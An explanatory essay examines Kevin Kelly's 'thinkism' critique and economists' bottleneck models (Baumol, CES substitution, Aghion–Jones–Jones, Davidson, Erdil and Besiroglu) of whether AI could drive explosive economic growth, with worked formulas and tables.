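# Kelly's thinkism and the economic bottleneck argument against AI-driven explosive growth

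## Kelly's 2008 argument and the economic idea of a bottleneck

Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without experiments or work in the world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the term in 2008 while criticizing forecasts of the Singularity, a future period in which self-improving machines would advance technology faster than anyone could follow. Economists make a related argument about growth. Output depends on many inputs, and when some of them become almost free, any essential input that stays scarce becomes a bottleneck that limits the total.

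Both arguments count against the prediction that AI capable of most human work would bring explosive growth, meaning that world output would rise by about 30% a year or more, ten times the usual rate. Kelly's is about scientific discovery and contains no mathematics. The economists' version has formulas, and much of the disagreement is about the value of one number in them and which inputs people or machines can make more of.

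### The 2008 essay

In *Thinkism*, posted on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008, Kelly argued against a scenario from the Singularity Institute, an organization that promoted work on smarter-than-human AI. In the scenario, such an AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. A few hours later it has solved protein folding, the problem of predicting what shape a chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to laboratories that synthesize protein fragments, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

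Kelly sees nothing that would prevent a machine as smart as a person, and he thinks a smarter one is probable, perhaps well before 2045. He supposes that one appears on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Singularity forecaster, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He argues that the Singularity story confuses intelligence with work. The Singularity Institute had remarked that even humans could probably overcome the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly takes this as evidence that the institute assumed a lack of thinking was the only obstacle.

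Kelly thinks the scarce input is data that nobody has collected yet. No one can work out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature. An AI could not study every past nuclear experiment and produce a working fusion reactor in a day. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, which is very large and has to be built.

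Kelly's most durable point is that experiments on living things take at least days, and often months or years, and thinking faster does not make a cell metabolize faster. He agrees that people will simulate atoms and cells to get around this, and that they will speed the simulations up, but someone will still have to test the simulations against real cells, at the pace of real cells.

Kelly concedes that a super AI would accelerate science, as ordinary computers already have, and that it would ask questions no human would ask. He denies that it would make discoveries within "the minute, hour, day or year" of its arrival. But he opens the essay by telling readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, and an argument against instant discovery does not support that claim. Science that ran ten times faster than today's would be consistent with everything he says about cells and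 colliders, and it would still transform the world well within one lifetime. He never puts a number on the acceleration he expects.

Kelly returned to the subject in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (27 April 2017) and in a short undated post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, which probably dates from 2017 or later because it follows the essay in the blog's numbering. The post repeats the examples of aging and fusion and gives a longer list of what intelligence lacks. Besides data and experience, Kelly names creativity, imagination, intuition and persistence, and he suggests that humans can supply them. If anything, the longer list weakens his case, because no software can alter a cell's metabolism, whereas nothing obvious stops a machine from being imaginative or persistent. The post's more useful addition is Kelly's claim that artificial intelligence is becoming a commodity and that people will be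 able to buy as much of it as they can afford. This turns his complaint about futurists into a question about what happens when one ingredient of discovery becomes cheap and the others do not.

### Replies

The fullest answer is *Think Twice* (2013), a long blog essay probably by the futurist writer Michael Anissimov. It accepts that science needs experiments but disputes how many it needs and how long they must take.

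A little arithmetic shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a research project needs *h* years of thinking and *r* rounds of experiments, each lasting *d* years, and that scientists cannot plan one round until they have the results of the last. The project takes

T = h + r × d.

A project with two years of thinking and four rounds of two years each takes ten years. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take eight years and run only 1.25 times faster, which is Kelly's point. *Think Twice* proposes ways to reduce *r* and *d*.

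Choosing experiments better lowers *r*. The essay suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. No evidence backs that ratio, but the essay offers historical cases in which people had everything they needed and failed to put it together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but nobody flew one until 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about thirty bronze gears from around 100 BC, had no equal in complexity for some 1,400 years. Such cases make it plausible that today's scientific literature also holds unnoticed answers, but they cannot show how many, or whether the answer to aging is among them.

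Parallel work also lowers *r*, though it takes more money and machinery. The essay describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanoliters of each. Each reaction takes as long as before, but if a problem has two stages with ten options at each, a laboratory that can test all hundred combinations together finishes in one round, while a smaller one needs two. Miniaturization lowers the cost, since better sensors might get from ten cells the information that once took a million.

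Simulation targets *d*. Kelly's best counterargument, from 2017, is that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in every cell of a body would run slower than the body does. He allows that simplified models help scientists pick the most promising paths. As a general limit, though, the argument is weaker than it seems, because simplification does little harm when scientists know which details they can drop. Astronomers leave out nearly everything about a planet when they compute where it will be in a thousand years, and they lose almost no accuracy. *Think Twice* makes the related point that once experiments have verified part of a model, nobody has to repeat them, which is why engineers can design a bridge by calculation. Scientists do not yet know which details of cells they can safely leave out, and finding out takes experiments.

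The essay also cites the Second World War, when engineers produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. The essay's guess is that this was three or four times the earlier pace. Physical processes ran at their usual speed, so invention had evidently been going slower than they allowed. But the example also supports Kelly, because the increase in thought came with an increase in physical work. The Manhattan Project had enormous plants for separating uranium and making plutonium as well as brilliant physicists.

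*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, responds to Kelly's 2017 essay by arguing that superintelligence could exist even if all of his claims were true, because it only has to outperform people. That is correct, but it doesn't refute his claim about thinkism, because a machine could outperform every biologist and still have to wait for experiments on mice to finish.

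So the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The hard cases are those where *d* is long and nobody knows how to shorten it. Testing whether a treatment lengthens human life takes only one round, but that round lasts decades unless researchers find an early sign in the blood or tissue that reliably stands in for survival. Confirming that the sign is reliable also takes years.

### Proteins, proofs and untested hypotheses

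Protein folding, the first scientific problem solved in the story Kelly mocked, is a good test of his argument because AI later solved much of it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them, and in 2024 two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many structures as laboratories had determined in half a century.

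AlphaFold supports both sides of the argument. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Crystallographers had worked out most of those structures one at a time, often over months or years. Without that labor the system would have had little to learn from, as Kelly would have predicted. But once the data existed, computation drew far more from it than the experimenters had, and for many purposes a prediction now replaces an experiment. Kelly's essay barely allowed for that. The rest of the Singularity Institute's story did not happen, because knowing a protein's shape was an early step toward new medicines, and the later steps still require laboratories and clinics.

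Mathematics is the field where thinkism ought to be true, because a proof needs no laboratory, and in 2026 it looked true there. On 6 October OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions to 63% of them and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and spent an average of three hours of ordinary computing on each result, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000 per result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counts it among dozens of open problems that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved within a few months.

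Taken literally, the claim that intelligence alone cannot solve problems is false, since here it solved dozens that people had worked on for decades. But Kelly's examples all came from biology and physics, and the contrast between those fields and mathematics is what one would expect from his reasoning. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, attributes the difference to the time and money needed to check an answer. A computer can verify a candidate proof almost instantly and for almost no money, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result only partly settles the question.

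The new theorems have also changed little outside mathematics so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but by far too little to matter in any real device. Aaronson expects some of the new ideas to prove useful once people (or AI models) have absorbed and applied them, as has often happened in the history of mathematics. But that takes time, and it is not obvious that proving more theorems would make it happen sooner.

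There is survey evidence for the rest of science. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about AI's effect on their work. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. Robots offer limited help for now. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that anything involving animals is much harder.

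A backlog of untested ideas is what scientists would see if testing were a bottleneck, but the survey is weaker evidence of one than it first appears. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented, and 59% of the sample did not report a growing backlog. A longer queue of hypotheses also doesn't show how many discoveries result. Scientists with more ideas to choose from may test better ones, which is the mechanism that *Think Twice* relied on. In *Science at the Frontier*, a separate study of academic users of ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. They also warn that gains in some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. The size of the effect depends on how well the fast tasks can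 substitute for the slow ones, which economists have a way to measure.

### Baumol's two sectors and the elasticity of substitution

William Baumol published the economic argument in 1967, 41 years before Kelly's, in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. He used it to explain why the costs of services such as education and live performance kept rising. His example of a service whose productivity is hard to raise was a horn quintet. A half-hour piece for five players takes two and a half hours of labor, and will still take that much next century.

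Baumol's model has two sectors that use only labor. Output per worker grows every year in the progressive sector and stays constant in the stagnant one. Because workers can change jobs, the stagnant sector has to match wages that rise with productivity in the progressive sector, so its product becomes steadily more expensive relative to the other. The stagnant sector shrinks if buyers give up its product, but if they keep buying the two products in the same proportion, workers must move into it.

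Suppose 100 workers are split evenly between the two sectors, and output per worker in the progressive sector rises tenfold. To keep the two outputs in step, about 91 workers must now be in the stagnant sector and 9 in the progressive one. Output of both products rises by a factor of 1.82. Even if productivity in the progressive sector rose without limit, total output could at most double, because the stagnant sector can only grow from 50 workers to 100. In Baumol's model, the growth rate of the whole economy therefore falls toward zero even though productivity in the progressive sector keeps growing at the same rate.

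Economists now use the term Baumol effect for the general pattern in which sectors that improve fast become cheap and shrink as a share of spending, so slow sectors count for more in total growth. The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers or producers can switch from one thing to the other. σ is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, and laboratories respond by using 0.5% more thinking per experiment, then σ is 0.5.

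The standard formula with this property is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". For two inputs A and B with equal weight it is

Y = [½A^ρ + ½B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The substitution parameter ρ (rho) carries the same information as σ in another form, and it is negative whenever σ is below 1. Let A be thinking, B experiments and Y discoveries, and start with both inputs at 1, so that output is also 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2/(1/A + 1/B). Now raise thinking tenfold and leave experiments alone. Output goes to 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82. Raise thinking without limit and the term 1/A vanishes, which leaves an output of 2. (These are Baumol's numbers again. His sectors, with proportions fixed and workers free to move, lead to the same formula.)

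An input can also become so abundant that it accounts for little of total spending. At σ = 0.5, when thinking becomes ten times as plentiful, its price relative to experiments falls a hundredfold. Spending on thinking, which initially equaled spending on experiments, falls to a tenth of it, and thinking's share of the budget drops from 50% to 9%.

Other values of σ give very different results for the same tenfold increase in A:

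| σ | Output when A rises tenfold | Output when A rises without limit | Share of spending on A after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 16 | 36% |
| 1 | 3.16 | no ceiling | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | no ceiling | 76% |

When σ is below 1, each input is essential and output has a ceiling, which rises quickly as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) times the starting level, or 512 times at σ = 0.9. Kelly's claim that experiments are essential implies that σ is below 1, but depending on its exact value, unlimited thought could double the output of science or multiply it several hundred times.

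The link between Kelly and the economists is an analogy. His essay cites no economist, and the economic argument comes separately from Baumol. The two arguments also treat time differently. Kelly objects that experiments take time, and a second laboratory does not make the first one's cells divide any sooner. The CES function includes only quantities of inputs, not waiting time, so a second laboratory adds to B. The formula also holds σ fixed, but AlphaFold shows that σ can change. Fifty years of laboratory work turned computation from a poor substitute for determining a protein's structure experimentally into a good one.

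The analogy does help to sort the replies to Kelly into two groups. Simulation and better use of old data raise σ, because they let thinking do work that used to need a laboratory. Robotic screening and miniaturization raise B. Raising B matters more than the example above suggests, because the example kept B at 1. If cheap intelligence also helps to build laboratories, robots and power plants, B grows too, and when both inputs rise tenfold, output rises tenfold at every value of σ.

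## 2017 to 2019: Aghion, Jones and Jones put the bottleneck into a growth model

In Baumol's model the stagnant sector stays stagnant forever. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (working paper 2017, book chapter 2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones let tasks move out of that sector as machines become able to do them. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, so they could test their model against the historical record. For most of the twentieth century machines took over more and more work in the United States, yet the growth rate and capital's share of income (the part that goes to the owners of machines and buildings) stayed roughly constant.

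An earlier model by the economist Joseph Zeira fails that test. It sets σ at 1, and output per person then grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 4% when they do three quarters. Capital's share also rises, because it equals α. Aghion and colleagues avoid this by setting σ below 1, which makes every task essential.

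### A race between automation and falling prices

Output in their model is a CES combination of a great many tasks, with ρ below 0. Machines do a fraction β of the tasks and people do the rest. If the economy spreads its capital K evenly over the automated tasks and its labor L evenly over the others, output is

Y = A[β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A now stands for the general level of technology. With ρ = −1, which is the same as σ = 0.5, this becomes Y = A/[β²/K + (1 − β)²/L].

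Two forces pull on capital's share of income. Automating more tasks raises it, because machines then earn money on more of them. Accumulating more capital lowers it through the Baumol effect, since it makes automated goods cheaper. The ratio of capital's income to labor's is

(β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ.

If ρ = −1, machines do half the tasks, and there are four units of capital per worker, then capital earns a quarter as much as labor, or 20% of income. If the machines' share of tasks rises to 60%, capital's share of income rises to 36%. But if capital per worker then grows from four units to nine, capital's share falls back to 20%.

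In the main case, firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks every year, and A stays fixed, so that automation is the only technical progress. The automated share approaches 100% but never gets there. Workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labor, and output grows at a rate that tends to

θ(1 − ρ)/(−ρ), which equals θ/(1 − σ).

With θ = 1% and ρ = −1, growth is 2% a year, close to the historical rate in rich countries. At that value of θ, automating half of the remaining tasks takes 69 years. In the paper's simulation, capital's share of income starts at zero and settles near one third, although machines end up doing almost all tasks. Workers keep about two thirds of income because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

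This result holds only if θ is small enough. The condition appears only in a footnote, where Aghion, Jones and Jones credit it to Pascual Restrepo. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy invests 21% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year, and A is 1. With θ = 1% and ρ = −1, capital settles at three times annual output and earns one third of income, as in the simulation. The same investment can expand the capital stock by at most 16% a year. If firms automate more than 8% of the remaining tasks each year, the formula gives growth above 16%, which investment cannot support. Capital then becomes the scarce input, its share of income approaches 100%, and growth settles at 16%. So people can remain essential to some tasks without holding growth down, if firms automate those tasks quickly enough.

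The model takes the pace of automation as given, and Aghion and colleagues say economists do not know enough to derive it. When they add ordinary technical progress of 2% a year and choose a pace of automation that keeps capital's share constant, growth accelerates instead of settling down. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as data about it accumulate. Automation then outpaces the bottleneck effect even when tasks are poor substitutes, and capital's share keeps rising. Jones and Tonetti (2026) also make the pace of automation an outcome of their model.

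### Automating research

The part of the paper closest to Kelly's claim applies the same formula to discovery. Goods now need only labor and ideas, Y = AL, and the idea production function is

new ideas per year = A^φ × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(S/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

S is the number of researchers and β is the share of research tasks that machines do. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make the next discovery easier and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

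Suppose that AI takes over half of all research tasks and then stops advancing. As capital accumulates, machine work becomes so plentiful that it no longer limits research, and the bracketed term approaches a multiple of S. With ρ = −1 the multiple is 4, so research proceeds as if there were four times as many researchers. If φ is 0, ideas arrive four times as fast, and growth jumps. But as the stock of ideas grows, the same yearly addition becomes a smaller percentage of it, and growth eventually returns to the rate at which the number of researchers grows. Technology ends up four times as advanced as it would have been, which is a level effect. The same happens, with a different multiple, whenever φ is below 1. A single round of automation raises growth permanently only if φ equals 1.

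If machines instead take over a fraction θ of the remaining research tasks every year, long-run growth is [θ/(1 − σ) + n]/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. With θ = 1%, σ = 0.5, φ = 0 and no growth in the number of researchers, technology improves by 2% a year indefinitely. In the older models that this one extends, growth would stop if the number of researchers stopped growing.

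In this model, laboratories and colliders count as capital, which an economy can accumulate, while the people who run them stay scarce. Kelly instead expected plentiful thinkers and too few experiments. The algebra works equally well for his case, but then it matters whether more money can buy more experiments, and usually it can.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, later calculated how much smarter machines speed up research in a laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1% times their share of research spending, or 0.3% if that share is 30%. Because of the Baumol effect, the share falls as machines get better at these tasks, but it rises when they take over new ones. So each further improvement at the same tasks speeds up progress less, unless machines also take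 over new tasks.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies the task model to AI research itself, holding the number of researchers and the amount of computing hardware fixed. Better AI automates more of this research, so the model determines the pace of automation instead of taking it as given. Growth can then explode even if σ is below 1 and people always keep some tasks, provided two conditions hold. The human share must shrink fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and the amount of research AI does per unit of computing must rise enough. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1 and estimates the ratios at 3.45 and 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. In *When Does Automating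 AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it does not test the kind of bottleneck that Kelly described.

### When growth explodes

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Since infinite output is impossible, a Type II result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

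Full automation of goods production gives Type I. Output is then simply A × K, and machines build more machines with no help from scarce labor. If s is the share of output invested, δ the share of capital that wears out each year and g the growth rate of technology, output grows at

g + sA − δ.

If technology improves by 2% a year, the investment and depreciation figures above give growth of 18% when A is 1. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 39%, well past the threshold for explosive growth.

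Fully automating research can cause a Type II explosion, even if people still make all the goods. Ideas raise output, output pays for more research machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If φ is above 0, each doubling of technology eventually takes less time than the last. If the first doubling took ten years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty years. If φ is negative, as it would be if ideas are getting harder to find, automating research alone does not cause an explosion. Using a wider set of models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production reliably speeds up growth, while automating only research may not.

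Partial automation is enough if σ is 1. Let *a* be the automated share of goods tasks and *b* that of research tasks, and suppose that a 1% improvement in technology raises output by η%. A Type II explosion occurs when

γ = η/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ)

is greater than 1. γ (gamma) measures how strongly an increase in ideas comes back as further ideas, after passing through output and capital. Take η = 1 and φ = −1, so that ideas get harder to find. With a third of each kind of task automated, γ is 0.25, and an initial burst of ideas dies away. With three quarters automated it is 1.5, and growth explodes. (The published proof contained a mistake, which Philip Trammell found and repaired. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, has since posted a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The result stands.)

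With σ above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without new automation, because capital can replace researchers altogether. Capital has been accumulating for centuries and growth has not exploded, which is a reason to think that σ has been no higher than 1. This history is weaker evidence about the future, since better AI could make capital a closer substitute for people.

In the paper's last example, which is close to the story Kelly attacked, an AI improves its own intelligence and its productivity at cognitive tasks goes to infinity. If physical tasks are essential, this has little direct effect on output. But Aghion, Jones and Jones also give an equation in which greater intelligence speeds up innovation in physical tasks, and then output explodes too. In a footnote, they give the alternative that physical productivity has a fixed maximum. Neither assumption rests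 on evidence about how far intelligence can improve physical work, which is what Kelly and his critics disagreed about.

### Fish, power plants and idle inventors

The paper then lists objections to a singularity. The simplest is that AI may never be able to do some essential tasks. Even if it can do all of them, limits on the search for ideas and limits set by nature could still apply.

The search for ideas may inherently have diminishing returns. Human researchers need longer and longer to learn what their predecessors discovered. An AI that can absorb far more of the literature might escape that problem, but not a shortage of good ideas left to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare research to fishing, where a better fisherman does not change what is in the pond. In their model, such a shortage means a low φ, which can prevent explosive growth when only research is automated.

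The objection about natural laws is closest to Kelly's. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat any engine can turn into work. When σ is below 1, the tasks that are hardest to improve eventually determine growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that the gains in computing speed have not accelerated economic growth.

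That is a fair warning about extrapolating from computing, but Carnot's theorem limits a power plant's output per unit of fuel, not the number of plants. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that if machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply, the economy can still grow by accumulating capital. To limit growth, an input must be something that investment cannot multiply. Land and natural resources are the obvious candidates, but Trammell and Korinek note that resources earn less than 5% of income and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy Earth receives from sunlight. They calculate that full automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold even with land as a fixed input earning 5% of income. Waiting time, which the CES formula leaves out, is a better candidate for some kinds of research.

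The final objection is that AI could remove the incentive to innovate. In the paper's appendix, each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that needs human research. If AI makes the first step instantaneous, rivals replace every new product almost at once, nobody can profit from the human step, and growth stops. This is the least convincing of the objections. It fails if AI can do the second step too, as Aghion, Jones and Jones acknowledge. It also assumes that speeding up the first step costs nothing. If it is expensive, firms have no reason to pay for it once the human step is unprofitable.

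### Slow growth and living standards

Critics can accept this mathematics and still deny that low growth would mean an economy much like today's. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains that GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. Suppose software output rises by 50% a year and nothing else changes. While software takes 20% of spending, it adds ten percentage points to GDP growth. Once it is so cheap that it takes only 1%, it adds half a point, although its output still rises by 50% a year. In *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease*, a fast-improving invention therefore gives a static economy a temporary boost and a lasting benefit that GDP does not capture.

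The criticism is right that low growth late in the process does not show how much people gained earlier. But having a million times as much software does not make anyone a million times better off. In the CES formula with equal weights, an unlimited supply of one good is worth as much as doubling both goods at σ = 0.5, or multiplying both by 512 at σ = 0.9. That gain would have shown up in GDP as it happened. The size of the hidden transformation therefore depends on σ, as does the size of the growth explosion.

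GDP can miss more than this if tastes change as people get richer or if statisticians overlook new and better goods. The standard example is William Nordhaus's history of lighting, which found that official price indexes missed most of an enormous fall in the cost of light. New substitutes can also weaken the bottleneck. Baumol himself observed that recordings and broadcasts had become close substitutes for live performance, his favorite example of a stagnant service.

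All of this applies to things people consume, but not to hypotheses. A patient gets nothing from a billion good ideas about aging until someone tests one and turns it into a treatment. If the bottleneck is in research, slow progress does mean that people are waiting for results.

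## 2021 to 2025: the modelers of explosive growth reply

Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that growth could explode if machines did every task, but they did not estimate how likely that was. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), tried to estimate the likelihood in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He asked whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century, and concluded that it does not.

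Davidson points out that growth in world output took more than six thousand years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and then about five hundred to reach 3%. He explains the acceleration by a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. For most of history labor was an accumulable input, meaning that more output led to more of it. The loop broke in rich countries around 1880, because families began to have fewer children as they got richer. Income per person in the richest countries has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. If AI could do any job for less than a person costs, more output could again lead to more labor, and Davidson would expect growth to resume accelerating.

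The historical evidence for this loop is thin. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another 10,000 years ago and found that their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson concedes that data from before 1500 are too poor to rule out that growth was flat for thousands of years and then rose only once, around the industrial revolution. A single rise would give less reason to expect another.

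On Baumol's objection, Davidson accepts that a fixed set of essential tasks that nobody can automate would stop growth from rising without limit. But he thinks a long surge could come first. Suppose the last bottleneck is human carers. While care is a small part of spending, producing more of other goods can still raise total output, and growth slows only when care takes up most of the budget. Automation could also speed up. If machines take over half of people's remaining tasks in one period, two thirds of the rest in the next and three quarters in the one after that, people are left with 50%, then 17%, then 4% of the tasks they started with. Growth can then keep accelerating even though some tasks always remain for people, provided that technology also improves enough for investment to keep up.

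Kelly's objection gets much less attention. Davidson lists physical experiments as a possible bottleneck, alongside regulation and the transport of materials. He answers the whole list by arguing that people would have huge incentives to remove bottlenecks, and that China has already grown at about 10% a year. He gives a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, and says he did very little research on this.

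Davidson uses that 25% in his overall estimate of the chance of explosive growth. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job a person can do remotely. If it can, he gives a 60% chance of explosive growth. He gets the 60% by multiplying an 80% chance that growth theory is right about AI workers by a 75% chance that no bottleneck intervenes. Multiplying 45% by 60%, and adding a little for other causes, gives about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100. He says that on another day his answer might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

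### How much has to be accumulable

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised July 2024), Erdil and Besiroglu tried to quantify the arguments for and against explosive growth. They were then at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

Their first argument makes Davidson's loop precise. Let *d* be the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1% and technology stays the same. Higher output also pays for more research. From work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate that 1% more research input eventually raises technology by 0.32%. (In the notation used earlier, φ is about −2.1, so ideas are getting much harder to find, and 0.32 is 1/(1 − φ).) Growth accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1:

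d + 0.32 > 1, or d > 0.68.

*d* is currently at most about 0.4, because capital can be accumulated but labor cannot. Doubling capital and research input then multiplies output by only 1.65, so each round of investment has less effect than the last. If AI lets labor be accumulated too, *d* gets close to 1, and doubling the inputs multiplies output by about 2.5.

*d* falls below the threshold only if land and other fixed inputs earn more than about a third of all income. When σ is below 1, the Baumol effect raises their share as other inputs become plentiful. If fixed inputs start at 5% of income and σ is 0.5, their share reaches 32% once the other inputs have grown ninefold, which lowers *d* to 0.68. At σ = 0.8, the other inputs would have to grow more than 6,000-fold to produce the same share. Erdil and Besiroglu raise the possibility of strong complementarity between fixed and accumulable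 inputs but do not estimate it.

Their second argument doesn't depend on technical progress. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow by 30% a year just by buying more of them, along with more capital. They calculate that each worker must cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves. At a saving rate of 20% the limit is $15,000, which is also their estimate of the cost of running as much computation as a human brain performs.

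Erdil and Besiroglu also cite a higher estimate of the brain's computation, which would make the cost ten times as large, but at the rate hardware was getting cheaper, that increase would be offset in about eight years. The omission of robots is more serious. They mention that industrial robot systems cost around $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the same formula would give growth of about 7% a year, even before allowing for wear.

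### A hundredfold rise with people still essential

The third argument answers Baumol directly. Suppose AI can do all but a fraction *f* of tasks, so cheaply that the automated ones no longer limit output. Before automation, every task gets an input of I, and output is A × I. Afterwards the automated tasks drop out of the CES formula, because ρ is negative and their inputs are practically unlimited. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets I/f. Output becomes

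A × [f × (I/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

so it has risen by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), which is the same as (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises a hundredfold. If people could not change tasks, it would rise only tenfold. The other factor of ten comes from having ten times as many people on each remaining task.

This is a level effect, so growth eventually falls back. But even at 30% growth a year, a hundredfold rise in output takes about 18 years. The table gives the rise in output for other values, with the years it would take at 30% growth in parentheses.

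| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000× (38) | 400× (23) | 89× (17) |
| 10% | 2,200× (29) | 100× (18) | 32× (13) |
| 25% | 100× (18) | 16× (11) | 8× (8) |
| 50% | 10× (9) | 4× (5) | 2.8× (4) |

Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would insist on human labor for only 5 to 10% of tasks, and that σ is about 0.7. They consider 25% of tasks and a σ of one third (ρ = −2) pessimistic, because estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines, which may differ from how easily one task can substitute for another. They also come from an economy where people still do a large share of the work.

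The reply fails if ρ is well below −2, if people keep a large share of the tasks, or if automation is slow. An eightfold rise in output over 40 years adds only about 5% a year to growth. AI labor will also be limited. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, AI that did nine times as much of each automated task as people once did would raise output about ninefold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labor force.

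Like any CES formula, this one also leaves out waiting time, so it overstates what extra people could do for slow experiments.

### Land, energy and the last tasks

Growth sped up by a factor of about 30 after the first farmers and then hit one bottleneck, population. From this, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40% chance that growth will hit another bottleneck before it speeds up another tenfold. They lower that estimate after looking at the most likely bottlenecks, which are land, energy and capital.

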